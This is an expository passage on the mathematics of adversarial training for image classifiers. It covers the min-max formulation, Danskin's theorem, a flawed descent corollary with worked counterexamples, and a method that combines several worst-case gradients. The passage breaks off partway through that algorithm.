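# Convexity Assumptions in the Robust Optimisation of Deep Networks

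## Robust training and the conditions its theory assumes

Robust training, which most papers call adversarial training, fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not spoil the output. It was developed around image classifiers. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change to the pixels that no human viewer would notice, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Robust training fits the network to such images. At every update, an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each training example, and the optimiser then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form most later work uses, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial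 Training with Large Step Sizes*, report that the field still regards it as the de facto approach.

The underlying idea comes from robust optimisation, an older field that seeks decisions whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace it to papers by the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards. Many of the field's guarantees depend on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, and it lacks several other properties that textbook results require. Different conclusions depend on different properties, so it helps to define the problem carefully.

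### The min-max problem

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a network, listed as one vector. For a training example with input x and label y, the inner loss g(θ, δ) is the loss the network incurs when the input is x + δ instead of x. The shift δ must lie in a perturbation set S, which is compact (closed and bounded), so that a continuous g attains its maximum there. In image work S is usually the l-infinity ball of radius ε, meaning that each pixel may change by at most ε. The robust loss of the example is

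φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ),

and robust training on n examples is the problem

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of gᵢ(θ, δᵢ).

A low robust loss is a strong property because φ covers every shift in S, and hence every attack confined to S, including attacks not yet invented. Each example has its own shift, so each maximum can be taken independently. The average of the maxima therefore equals the maximum of the average over all shifts jointly, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) write out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. This allows most of the theory to treat a single example.

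### One training iteration

Cevher (2023) describes the procedure as a loop in the *Mathematics of Data* lecture notes. One pass with the usual attack goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, run the PGD attack (projected gradient ascent on δ). Start from a random δ in S and repeat the update δ ← Proj(δ + α sign(∇_δ g(θ, δ))). The step size is α, and Proj maps a point outside S to the nearest point of S. For an l-infinity ball, Proj simply clips every coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε.
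3. Hold the resulting δ fixed and compute the parameter gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ).
4. Average these gradients over the batch and take the outer step, θ ← θ − η × (average gradient), with learning rate η.

For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. Seven attack steps require seven gradients with respect to the input before the one gradient used to update the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

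The theoretical difficulty lies in step 3, where the outer step treats the attack's output as a constant even though it depends on θ. A sign-based attack leaves little choice, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues note that gradient descent then cannot anticipate how the adversary will react to a change in the parameters. The usual justification for treating the output as constant is Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result on the derivatives of a maximum. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the outer step at a true maximiser does not always reduce φ, contrary to a well-known corollary drawn from the theorem.

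### Slopes of a function with kinks

A maximiser at θ is any δ in S with g(θ, δ) = φ(θ). The maximiser set S⋆(θ) collects all of them. When the identity of the maximiser jumps as θ moves, φ can have a kink, and an ordinary gradient need not exist there. The directional derivative still makes sense in many such cases:

φ′(θ; h) = limit, as t falls to 0 through positive values, of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t.

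Because the limit is one-sided, reversing h does not always reverse the sign of φ′, although it does when the function is differentiable. For example, |θ| has directional derivative +1 at zero both to the left and to the right. A descent direction at θ is an h along which φ falls for every sufficiently small step, and h is guaranteed to be one if φ′(θ; h) is negative.

A subgradient of a convex function φ at θ is a vector v such that φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′. This means v is the slope of a linear function that touches φ at θ and never exceeds φ. For example, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |θ| at its kink, θ = 0.

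Without convexity, such a supporting line may not exist. The common substitute is Francis Clarke's generalised gradient. It uses a directional derivative φ°(θ; h), defined as the largest limiting value of [φ(z + th) − φ(z)] / t as z approaches θ and t falls to 0. The generalised gradient at θ is the set of all v with v·h ≤ φ°(θ; h) for every h. For convex functions, these v are the subgradients. A stationary point of φ is a θ whose generalised gradient contains zero. This is a weak property, since the function −|θ| has a stationary point at zero, where it takes its largest value.

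### Four conditions that papers run together

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) justifies the outer step with Danskin's theorem, which it states as the gradient of a maximum being equal to the gradient of the objective at the optimum. Its only caveat is that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact. Even with an exact attack, the equation also requires a unique maximiser and a differentiable g, but not convexity.

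*Convexity of g in θ*, for every fixed δ, makes φ convex and makes the gradient at any single maximiser a subgradient of φ. The argument takes one line. If δ̄ is a maximiser at θ, then for every other θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ̄) + ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄)·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄)·(θ′ − θ).

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, and the second is convexity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem with this assumption and uses it in just this way: find one maximiser, take the gradient there, and call it a subgradient. What a convergence proof then gains is control over distance. Let v be a subgradient at θ, let θ⁺ = θ − ηv be the next iterate, and let u be any fixed point. Expanding the square gives

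‖θ⁺ − u‖² ≤ ‖θ − u‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(u)) + η²‖v‖².

If u is a minimiser and θ is not, a small enough step brings θ closer to u, even if the step increases φ. Feng and Paudice start their analysis of robust logistic regression from a summed inequality of this kind. Convexity also ensures that every stationary point is a global minimum.

*Concavity of g in δ* concerns the attack. When S is convex, every local maximum of a concave function on S is global, so a proof can assume that gradient ascent with suitable steps approaches a true maximiser. Convexity in θ does not help with this. Suppose a model's score is w·ψ(x), with trainable weights w and fixed features ψ, as when one retrains only the last layer of a deep network. With the logistic loss, g is convex in w for every δ, and φ is convex too, but ψ may be so irregular that nobody can compute φ. For deep networks in general, Mądry and colleagues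 describe the outer problem as non-convex and the inner one as non-concave. A later section discusses how hard it is to find a true maximiser.

If g has a unique maximiser at θ and a parameter gradient that is continuous in (θ, δ), then φ is differentiable at θ, and ∇φ(θ) equals the parameter gradient of g at that maximiser. A proof can then treat the outer step as ordinary gradient descent on φ. Plain concavity in δ does not guarantee uniqueness, because a concave function can have a flat top. Uniqueness can also fail in a network. Liang and colleagues point out that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and ε is larger than the distance to the nearest decision boundary, a whole region of S attains the maximum. Smoother losses such as cross-entropy can break these ties, though the maximiser set may also become more complicated.

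*Differentiability of g in θ* lets a proof approximate g by a linear function near the current parameters, and formulas for φ′ are derived from this approximation. Proofs of convergence rates often also require smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for input z, do not satisfy even differentiability. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the problematic points have measure zero, so training will never reach them.

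That argument has a gap, because an attack does not pick δ at random. Take g(θ, δ) = −|θ − δ| with S = [−1, 1], a function that two ReLU units can produce. Its kinks lie on the line θ = δ, which has measure zero in the plane, but for every θ between −1 and 1 the maximiser is δ = θ, which is on that line. Liang and colleagues more carefully use a generalised Danskin theorem, which does not require differentiability but requires, among other conditions, that g be Clarke regular in θ, meaning that φ° and φ′ coincide for g. ReLU networks can have downward kinks, such as that of −|θ|, which violate this condition.

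### A convex case: logistic regression

There is a familiar model for which the loss is convex in the parameters and the maximum has a formula. Logistic regression assigns a label y of +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, and its loss at a shifted input is

g(w, δ) = log(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))).

Let S be the l-infinity ball of radius ε. Because log and exp are both increasing, the δ that maximises g is the δ that maximises −y w·δ. This is a sum of separate terms −y wⱼδⱼ, one per coordinate, each with |δⱼ| ≤ ε. The best choice is δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), the maximiser that *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) lists, and it contributes ε|wⱼ|. Adding up the coordinates gives ε times the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ = Σⱼ|wⱼ|, and so

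φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)).

*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) shows that the same steps work for other norms when ‖w‖₁ is replaced by the dual norm of w. Goodfellow and colleagues had published an early version of the l-infinity formula, but as printed it also multiplies the l1 term by the label, which is correct only for y = +1.

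For example, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.25, the clean score w·x is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 3. The perturbation that maximises the loss is δ = (−0.25, 0.25), which lowers the score to 0.25 and raises the loss from about 0.31 to about 0.58. The effect is larger in high dimensions because every pixel contributes to ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 and found an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under this attack with ε = 0.25.

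The formula is convex in w. Its exponent is convex because −y w·x is linear in w and a norm is convex. The function s ↦ log(1 + eˢ) is convex and increasing, so applying it to the exponent preserves convexity.

The other three conditions do not all hold in this model. As a function of δ, g is convex rather than concave. The inner problem is still easy because δ enters only through w·δ, and one signed gradient step from δ = 0 lands on the right corner of the ball. The maximiser is unique only when no weight is zero. If wⱼ = 0, every δⱼ between −ε and ε gives the same value of g, and φ generally has a kink at such w, although g is differentiable in w for each fixed δ. At w = 0, where Feng and Paudice start, every δ in S is a maximiser. To resolve the ambiguity, they use the subgradient of ‖w‖₁ whose j-th component is zero whenever wⱼ is zero, which is also PyTorch's convention.

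### Two layers are enough to lose convexity

Now put a second weight in front of the first. The smallest two-layer network has one input, one hidden unit without any nonlinearity, and one output, and it computes w₁w₂x. Ask it to return 1 for the input 1, with squared error as the loss:

(1 − w₁w₂)².

The loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where a convex function could not exceed 0. The midpoint is also a stationary point but not a minimum, because the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions. The single-weight model wx computes the same functions and its loss, (1 − w)², is convex, so the non-convexity comes from multiplying the parameters.

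Adding an adversary does not make the loss convex. If the input may shift by up to ε, the robust loss is (|1 − w₁w₂| + ε|w₁w₂|)². This equals ε² at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but still equals 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so the robust loss is not convex for any ε below 1.

The example works because flipping the signs of both weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In wider networks, swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged at every input, whatever the activation function, so the inner loss at every δ and φ stay the same. If φ were convex, averaging a parameter vector over all reorderings of a hidden layer could never raise φ. But averaging makes all the units in the layer identical, so the layer is equivalent to a single unit. Convexity would therefore imply that a layer of a thousand units can never achieve a lower robust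 loss than a layer of one.

A network with two ReLU units is a counterexample. With incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1, the units compute |x|, which fits the target value 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1 and has robust loss ε² under squared error (again for ε below 1). Exchanging the units gives a second parameter vector with the same loss. Halfway between the two vectors, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input and the loss is 1. However, the two vectors lie far apart, so the example does not rule out that φ is close to convex within the much smaller region that a training run visits.

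## Danskin's theorem and the corollary that does not follow

Danskin's theorem, the standard justification for the outer step, does not require a convex loss. John Danskin published it in 1966 and developed it in a 1967 monograph on max-min problems in weapons allocation. A later variant does assume convexity and reaches a different conclusion. Neither version implies that the outer step always lowers the robust loss if the attack is exact, though papers on robust training often cite the theorem for this claim.

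### The slope of a maximum

Assume that S is compact, that g is continuous, and that the parameter gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ) exists and is continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a one-sided directional derivative in every direction h, and

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S⋆(θ) of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ).

The slope of the worst-case loss at θ in direction h depends only on the shifts that attain the worst loss at θ. Any of these shifts can matter, because which one sets the slope depends on h.

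The proof has two halves. For the lower bound, take any maximiser δ at θ. After a move to θ + th, the robust loss is at least the loss at this old shift, so

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ) − g(θ, δ)] / t,

and the right-hand side tends to h·∇_θ g(θ, δ) as t falls to 0. For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximiser at the new point θ + th. Since g(θ, δₜ) cannot exceed φ(θ),

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≤ [g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ)] / t.

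By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side equals h·∇_θ g(θₜ, δₜ) for some θₜ between θ and θ + th. Because S is compact, some sequence of the δₜ converges to a shift δ₀ as t falls to 0, and δ₀ is a maximiser at θ because g is continuous. Along this sequence, the upper bound tends to h·∇_θ g(θ, δ₀), which is at most the maximum in the formula.

Neither half uses convexity in θ or concavity in δ. Cevher notes on a slide titled "General Danskin's Theorem" that the function need not be convex in the outer variable. *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) quotes the version in Bonnans and Shapiro's textbook, which likewise assumes only differentiability and continuity. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026), a paper on optimal transport, also weakens the compactness condition. Its version requires only that maximisers exist near θ and that, as the parameters approach θ, these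 maximisers have limits that are maximisers at θ, with gradients that also converge.

### One maximiser, or several that agree

If δ̄ is the only maximiser at θ, the formula reduces to φ′(θ; h) = h·v, where v = ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄). This is linear in h, so φ is differentiable at θ with gradient v. The slope along the outer step is φ′(θ; −v) = −‖v‖², so the step points in a descent direction unless v is zero.

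At the fixed maximiser, φ and g agree only to first order, though Mądry and colleagues explain the result by saying that they are locally the same. For example, let g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ² with S = [−1, 1]. For θ between −1 and 1, the unique maximiser is δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ². With δ fixed at its current value, g is a straight line in θ, tangent to the parabola. If θ moves by t, the line differs from the true robust loss by t². The adversary's reaction to a small update therefore changes the loss only to second order, which is why step 3 of the training loop can treat δ as a constant here.

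The argument does not need a unique maximiser. *Witnessing Magic (and other Quantum Resources)* (2026), which applies the theorem to measures of quantum resources, states that in the convex case φ is differentiable at θ if and only if all the maximisers have the same gradient. The same holds without convexity, because a maximum of several linear functions of h is linear only if those functions are all equal.

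If φ is assumed to be differentiable at θ, the lower bound above, applied to h and to −h, implies that the gradient at every maximiser equals ∇φ(θ). This is the envelope theorem of the economists Milgrom and Segal. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) relies on it for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. The paper assumes that the gradient exists and notes that Danskin's conditions in general guarantee only directional derivatives.

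### What convexity adds

The convex version of the theorem, which Cevher attributes to Dimitri Bertsekas, assumes that g is convex in θ for every δ. Then φ is convex, and its set of subgradients at θ is the convex hull of the gradients at all maximisers, which is the set of their weighted averages. (If g is not differentiable in θ, its subgradients replace the gradients.) The gradient at any single maximiser is in this hull and is therefore a subgradient, as the previous section showed. Without convexity, the same hull is Clarke's generalised gradient, provided that the gradient of g in θ is continuous.

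Throughout the table, we assume that S is compact, g and ∇_θ g are continuous, and the attack returns a true maximiser with gradient v.

| Further assumption | Conclusion about φ | Conclusion about the outer step |
|---|---|---|
| None | One-sided slopes exist in every direction and follow Danskin's formula | φ may rise, however small the step |
| All maximisers at θ have the same gradient v (in particular, if there is only one) | φ is differentiable at θ and ∇φ(θ) = v | −v is a descent direction unless v = 0 |
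| g is convex in θ for every δ | φ is convex, and its subgradients are the convex hull of the maximisers' gradients | φ may still rise, but a small enough step brings θ closer to every minimiser, unless θ is one already |

Liang and colleagues describe the outer step as a subgradient update justified by Danskin's theorem. That description is accurate for a convex loss, but it does not imply that φ decreases.

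### Corollary A.2, step by step

The stronger claim is Corollary A.2, in an appendix to the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. Let δ̄ be a maximiser at θ, and let v be the parameter gradient of the loss at (θ, δ̄). According to the corollary, −v is a descent direction for φ if v is nonzero.

1. Apply Danskin's theorem in the direction h = v, the positive gradient.
2. The theorem gives φ′(θ; v) as the supremum of v·∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all maximisers δ.
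3. Since δ̄ is one of these maximisers, the supremum is at least v·v = ‖v‖², which is positive if v is not zero.
4. "Therefore it gives a descent direction."

Steps 1 to 3 correctly prove that φ rises along +v. Step 4 then assumes that φ falls along −v. That would follow if φ were differentiable, but φ has only one-sided slopes at a kink and can rise in both directions.

Applying the theorem to the direction the optimiser actually takes gives

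φ′(θ; −v) = − min over δ in S⋆(θ) of v·∇_θ g(θ, δ).

Because δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the minimum is at most ‖v‖², and the slope of φ along −v is at least −‖v‖². The inequality in step 3 is therefore a lower bound on the slope, but a proof of descent needs a negative upper bound. The slope along −v is negative exactly when v has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser.

The same reasoning would be valid for an inner minimum. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* gives both cases. For V(θ) = min over δ of g(θ, δ), the directional derivative is the smallest of the products h·∇_θ g(θ, δ) instead of the largest. With h = −v, the smallest product is at most −‖v‖², so −v is a descent direction. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies such a problem, in which an attacker tunes a hidden trigger and a poisoned network together to lower the same objective. In robust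 training, the inner problem maximises the objective that the outer problem minimises. The directional derivative is then the largest product, which is at least −‖v‖², and this bound does not guarantee descent.

The corollary also fails at minima of φ. No direction descends from a minimum, so the corollary would require the parameter gradient to be zero at every maximiser there. The two-layer network w₁w₂x from the previous section is a counterexample. Its inner loss for the input 1 and target 1 is (1 − w₁w₂(1 + δ))², with |δ| ≤ ε. At (1, 1), where the robust loss has its minimum value ε², the shifts ε and −ε tie for the maximum. For ε = 0.1 their parameter gradients are (0.22, 0.22) and (−0.18, −0.18). The outer step shrinks both weights if the attack returns the positive shift and increases them if it returns the negative one. The robust loss rises in both cases, because the network's output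 becomes too small in the first and too large in the second.

The main text of the 2017 paper states, without giving the proof, that gradients at inner maximisers are descent directions for continuously differentiable functions, by Danskin's theorem. *TEAM* (2020), a paper on generating adversarial examples, repeats this almost word for word. In 2023, Latorre and colleagues published a counterexample to the corollary and pointed out that the robust loss can increase whatever the learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which applies the argument to language tasks, explains that this can happen because a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial version of an input may leave it more vulnerable to others.

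### The absolute value at zero

Cevher, a co-author of the correction, teaches it with a one-parameter example. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ and S = [−1, 1], so that

φ(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ = |θ|.

At θ = 0 every δ in S gives the value 0, so every δ is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so the outer step moves θ to −t for some t > 0, and the robust loss rises from 0 to t. If the attack returns δ = −1, the step moves θ to +t and the loss again rises to t. Only δ = 0 gives a zero gradient and leaves θ unchanged.

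This g is linear in θ and linear in δ, so it is convex in the parameters, concave in the perturbation and smooth in both. The attack is also exact. Every condition listed in the previous section holds except the uniqueness of the maximiser.

### A rise away from the minimum

One might object that zero is the minimum of |θ|, so there was nothing to gain there anyway. With two parameters the corollary also fails at points that are not minima. Let S be the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and let

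φ(θ) = max over δ in S of (δ₁θ₁ + 2δ₂θ₂) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂|.

At θ = (1, 0) a maximiser must have δ₁ = 1, but δ₂ is free, because it multiplies zero. The gradient at a maximiser is (1, 2δ₂). Suppose the attack returns δ = (1, 1), with gradient (1, 2). A step of size t, with t below 1, leads to (1 − t, −2t), where

φ = (1 − t) + 2 · 2t = 1 + 3t.

The robust loss rises for every such t, so a smaller learning rate does not help. Danskin's formula gives the same slope. Along −(1, 2), the tied gradients contribute −1 − 4δ₂, and the largest value is 3, at δ₂ = −1. The step protects the model against the shift the attack found but exposes it to the opposite shift in the second coordinate.

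A sign-based attack with a random start would often lead to this mistake. The derivative of g with respect to δ₂ is 2θ₂ = 0, so the attack never moves δ₂ from its starting value. For any δ₂, the slope of φ along the outer step is −1 + 4|δ₂|, which is negative only if |δ₂| < 1/4. If the start is uniform on the square, the outer step descends with probability 1/4. The safest choice is δ₂ = 0. If an attack returned both corners, (1, 1) and (1, −1), averaging their gradients would give the same direction as δ₂ = 0. Methods that combine several worst-case inputs build on this fact.

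Although φ rises, the step is not wasted. The minimiser of φ is (0, 0), and the squared distance to it changes from 1 to

(1 − t)² + (2t)² = 1 − 2t + 5t²,

which is below 1 for every t between 0 and 0.4. At t = 0.2 it reaches its lowest value, 0.8, while the robust loss has climbed to 1.6.

Repeating the step shows how the two quantities can come to differ. The run below uses a step size of 0.1, with the attack assumed to return 1 for any coordinate in which the maximisers tie.

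| Step | θ | φ(θ) | Squared distance to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.9, −0.2) | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0.7, −0.2) | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 8 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Every second step raises the robust loss by 0.3, and the next step lowers it by more than that. The distance falls steadily until step 9, when it grows slightly. After step 10 the run leaves the minimum again and alternates between losses of 0.5 and 0.

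### Where convexity enters the distance argument

The previous section quoted the inequality behind this behaviour. It rests on an identity that holds for any vectors θ, u and v and any step size η:

‖θ − ηv − u‖² = ‖θ − u‖² − 2η v·(θ − u) + η²‖v‖².

A small step along −v brings θ closer to u if v·(θ − u) is positive, whatever φ is. The argument uses convexity only to show that this product is positive. If the attack is exact and convexity holds, the gradient v at the maximiser the attack returned is a subgradient of φ, so v·(θ − u) is at least φ(θ) − φ(u), which is positive when φ(u) < φ(θ).

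If φ(θ) exceeds φ(u), any step size η between 0 and 2(φ(θ) − φ(u)) / ‖v‖² reduces the distance to u. At (1, 0) in the example, with u = (0, 0), this limit is 2 · 1/5 = 0.4, the value found above. At (0.2, 0) it is only 0.08, which is why the step of 0.1 from there increased the distance. A fixed step size eventually becomes too large for the remaining gap in loss, so convergence proofs usually assume shrinking steps or establish convergence only to a neighbourhood of the minimum.

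The derivation needs less than full convexity. The tangent inequality g(u, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ̄) + v·(u − θ) only has to hold at the current θ, for the one shift δ̄ that the attack found and one good solution u. A loss that is non-convex elsewhere could still satisfy the inequality throughout a training run.

When the inequality fails, a step can lead away from a minimiser. Start the two-layer network at w = (−0.5, −0.5) and take u = (1, 1), which minimises its robust loss. The product of the weights is 0.25, so the output is too small at every allowed shift, and the outer step makes both weights more negative. The step moves away from u, because v·(θ − u) is negative, and towards the other solution, (−1, −1), which is just as good. But a proof based on the distance to a fixed minimiser no longer applies, and for a larger network there is no general argument identifying a solution that the steps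 approach.

### Do ties matter if they are rare?

One defence of the corollary is that exact ties almost never occur. Under the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, φ is locally Lipschitz (its slopes are bounded near any point), so by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero. Wherever φ is differentiable, the envelope argument shows that the gradient at any maximiser equals ∇φ(θ), so the outer step is a descent direction unless this gradient is zero. If the initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, φ is differentiable at the starting point with probability one.

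*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for maxima of the form max over x in Z of θ·x, with Z compact. The two-parameter example has this form, with x = (δ₁, 2δ₂). Any choice of maximiser at each θ gives a weak derivative of the maximum, meaning a function that gives the correct value in every integral against a smooth test function. How ties are broken therefore does not affect averages over a region of parameters.

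The kinks form sets of measure zero, but ties can be much more common. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter scales a pixel, subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero for any pixel below a threshold brightness. If a background pixel and all its neighbours stay below the threshold under every allowed shift, and only these filters matter, then altering that pixel does not change the loss at the current parameters or any close to them. Infinitely many shifts therefore tie throughout a region of parameter space with positive measure. These ties are harmless, because all the tied shifts give the same loss and the same parameter gradient.

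The defence has two weaknesses. The first is that minimisation tends to end at kinks. If θ minimises φ and only one shift attains the maximum there, θ must also be a stationary point of the ordinary loss at that shifted input. Otherwise the minimum lies at a tie between shifts whose gradients differ, as in the two-layer network, where the losses from overshooting and undershooting the target are equal. Robust logistic regression shows how common this can be. For a single example, the loss increases with −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁, and the part that depends on wⱼ is −y wⱼxⱼ + ε|wⱼ|. If |xⱼ| is smaller than ε, the best value of wⱼ is exactly zero, whatever the other weights are, and φ has a kink there. With many examples, a weighted average of the products yxⱼ replaces yxⱼ, and every pixel whose average signal is weaker than ε receives weight zero. The nearly empty filters of the MNIST network look like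 the same effect, but this evidence is only suggestive, because a weight that appears as zero may just be very small, and Mądry and colleagues did not test whether shifts with different gradients tied for the maximum.

The other weakness is that a finite step can cross a kink without landing on it. Suppose the two-parameter example starts at (1, 0.01), where φ = 1.02. The maximiser (1, 1) is now unique, so φ is differentiable and −(1, 2) is a descent direction. But a step of 0.1 leads to (0.9, −0.19), where φ = 0.9 + 0.38 = 1.28. φ falls at a rate of 5 until the step length t reaches 0.005, where θ₂ = 0 and φ = 0.995. It then rises at a rate of 3, so any step longer than about 0.013 ends above the starting value.

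The kink, the line θ₂ = 0, has no area, but the region where a step with learning rate 0.1 raises φ does. When θ₁ is above 0.1, this region is the strip |θ₂| < 0.075. Once |θ₂| is below 0.2, each step moves θ₂ by 0.2 across zero, so θ₂ alternates between some positive value s and s − 0.2. Unless s lies between 0.075 and 0.125, every second step starts inside the strip and raises φ. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, this happens in three runs out of four. A smaller learning rate narrows the strip and shortens the steps in the same proportion, so the share stays at three quarters.

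Near-ties therefore matter for a finite step, as well as exact ties. Suppose no parameter gradient is longer than L and the step has length r. The loss at any fixed shift changes by at most Lr, and so does φ. Only shifts whose loss is within 2Lr of the maximum can therefore become the new worst case. *Quasi-difference-convexity* (2025) defines a set of this kind for the maximum of finitely many functions. It contains all pieces within a chosen tolerance of the maximum, not only those that attain it and determine the directional derivative.

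Near-ties seem to be the norm in trained networks. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a seminar talk at the University of Warwick, Cevher showed measurements of perturbations that an attack had found for the same input from different starting points. The perturbations were well separated, but their losses clustered around a value far above the loss on the clean input. This is evidence against a single dominant worst case. It does not establish whether the perturbations would move the parameters in different directions, since distant perturbations can have similar parameter gradients.

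Averaging over examples offers a better defence than measure zero does. Let v̄ be the average of the gradients that the attack returns for n examples, and let q be the fraction of examples whose maximisers have gradients that disagree. For all other examples the slope along −v̄ is what ordinary calculus predicts. Each of the disagreeing examples can add at most 2L‖v̄‖ to its predicted slope, so the average robust loss has a slope of at most

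−‖v̄‖² + 2qL‖v̄‖

along the outer step. This is negative whenever ‖v̄‖ is larger than 2qL. Early in training, when the average gradient is large, a few ties cannot turn descent into ascent. The guarantee lapses near a stationary point, where v̄ may be small while the individual gradients are not, and it covers only sufficiently small steps.

Mądry and colleagues support their corollary with a proof and an experiment, in which the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Cevher concedes that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". Such curves show a trend over many updates, and the run in the table also trends downward even though half of its steps raise the loss. The CIFAR10 curve also drops sharply whenever the learning rate decreases. Zigzagging across kinks would produce such drops. In the two-parameter example, cutting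 the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 at the minimum reduces the final oscillation from 0.5 to 0.05. But random batch selection has the same effect in ordinary training, without an adversary, so the two causes can't be distinguished from the curves.

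## Combining the gradients of several worst-case inputs

Danskin's formula also shows how to repair the outer step. The slope of φ in direction h is negative only if h has a negative inner product with the parameter gradient at every maximiser. When such a direction exists, the steepest one is the negative of the shortest vector in the convex hull of these gradients. Latorre and colleagues used this fact to build a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi).

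### The shortest vector in the hull

Let C be the convex hull of the gradients ∇_θ g(θ, δ) at all maximisers δ in S⋆(θ). Under the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, C is closed and bounded, so it contains a shortest vector w. Adding weighted averages to a set does not change the largest value of a linear function on it, and therefore

φ′(θ; h) = max over u in C of h·u.

Take any u in C. The segment from w to u lies in C, so no point on it is shorter than w. For every s between 0 and 1,

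‖w‖² + 2s w·(u − w) + s²‖u − w‖² ≥ ‖w‖².

Subtracting ‖w‖², dividing by s and letting s fall to 0 gives w·u ≥ ‖w‖². Equality holds at u = w, so

φ′(θ; −w) = −‖w‖².

φ falls at rate ‖w‖ per unit of distance along −w. No direction gives a faster decrease, because w belongs to C and so φ′(θ; h) ≥ h·w ≥ −‖w‖ for any h of length 1. If w is zero, no direction has a negative slope, so θ is a stationary point.

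At the point (1, 0) of the two-parameter example, φ(θ) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂|, the hull is the segment from (1, −2) to (1, 2). Its shortest vector is (1, 0), and φ falls at rate 1 along (−1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the parameters move to (0.9, 0), then (0.8, 0), and reach the minimum at (0, 0) after ten steps. φ falls by 0.1 at each step. The single-attack run in the previous section also needed ten steps, so the better direction makes the descent steadier here without making it faster. At the minimum, the hull contains zero and the combined method stops, while the single-attack run begins to oscillate.

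The two-layer network behaves similarly at its minimum (1, 1). Its tied gradients, (0.22, 0.22) and (−0.18, −0.18), cancel with weights 0.45 and 0.55.

A step against the plain average of the tied gradients can increase φ. If the gradients are (1, 4) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 1.5). The dot product of this average with (1, −1) is −0.5, so φ rises along minus the average. The shortest weighted average puts weight 0.2 on (1, 4) and 0.8 on (1, −1), which gives (1, 0) again. For two different gradients a and b, the shortest weighted average puts weight b·(b − a) / ‖a − b‖² on a, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1.

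### Danskin's Descent Direction

Infinitely many maximisers may tie, so DDi uses a finite sample of M attacks. An appendix to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* restates the algorithm. One update goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of K training examples.
2. For each example, run the PGD attack from M different starting points.
3. For each m from 1 to M, compute the parameter gradient at the m-th shift of every example and average over the batch. Call the result v_m.
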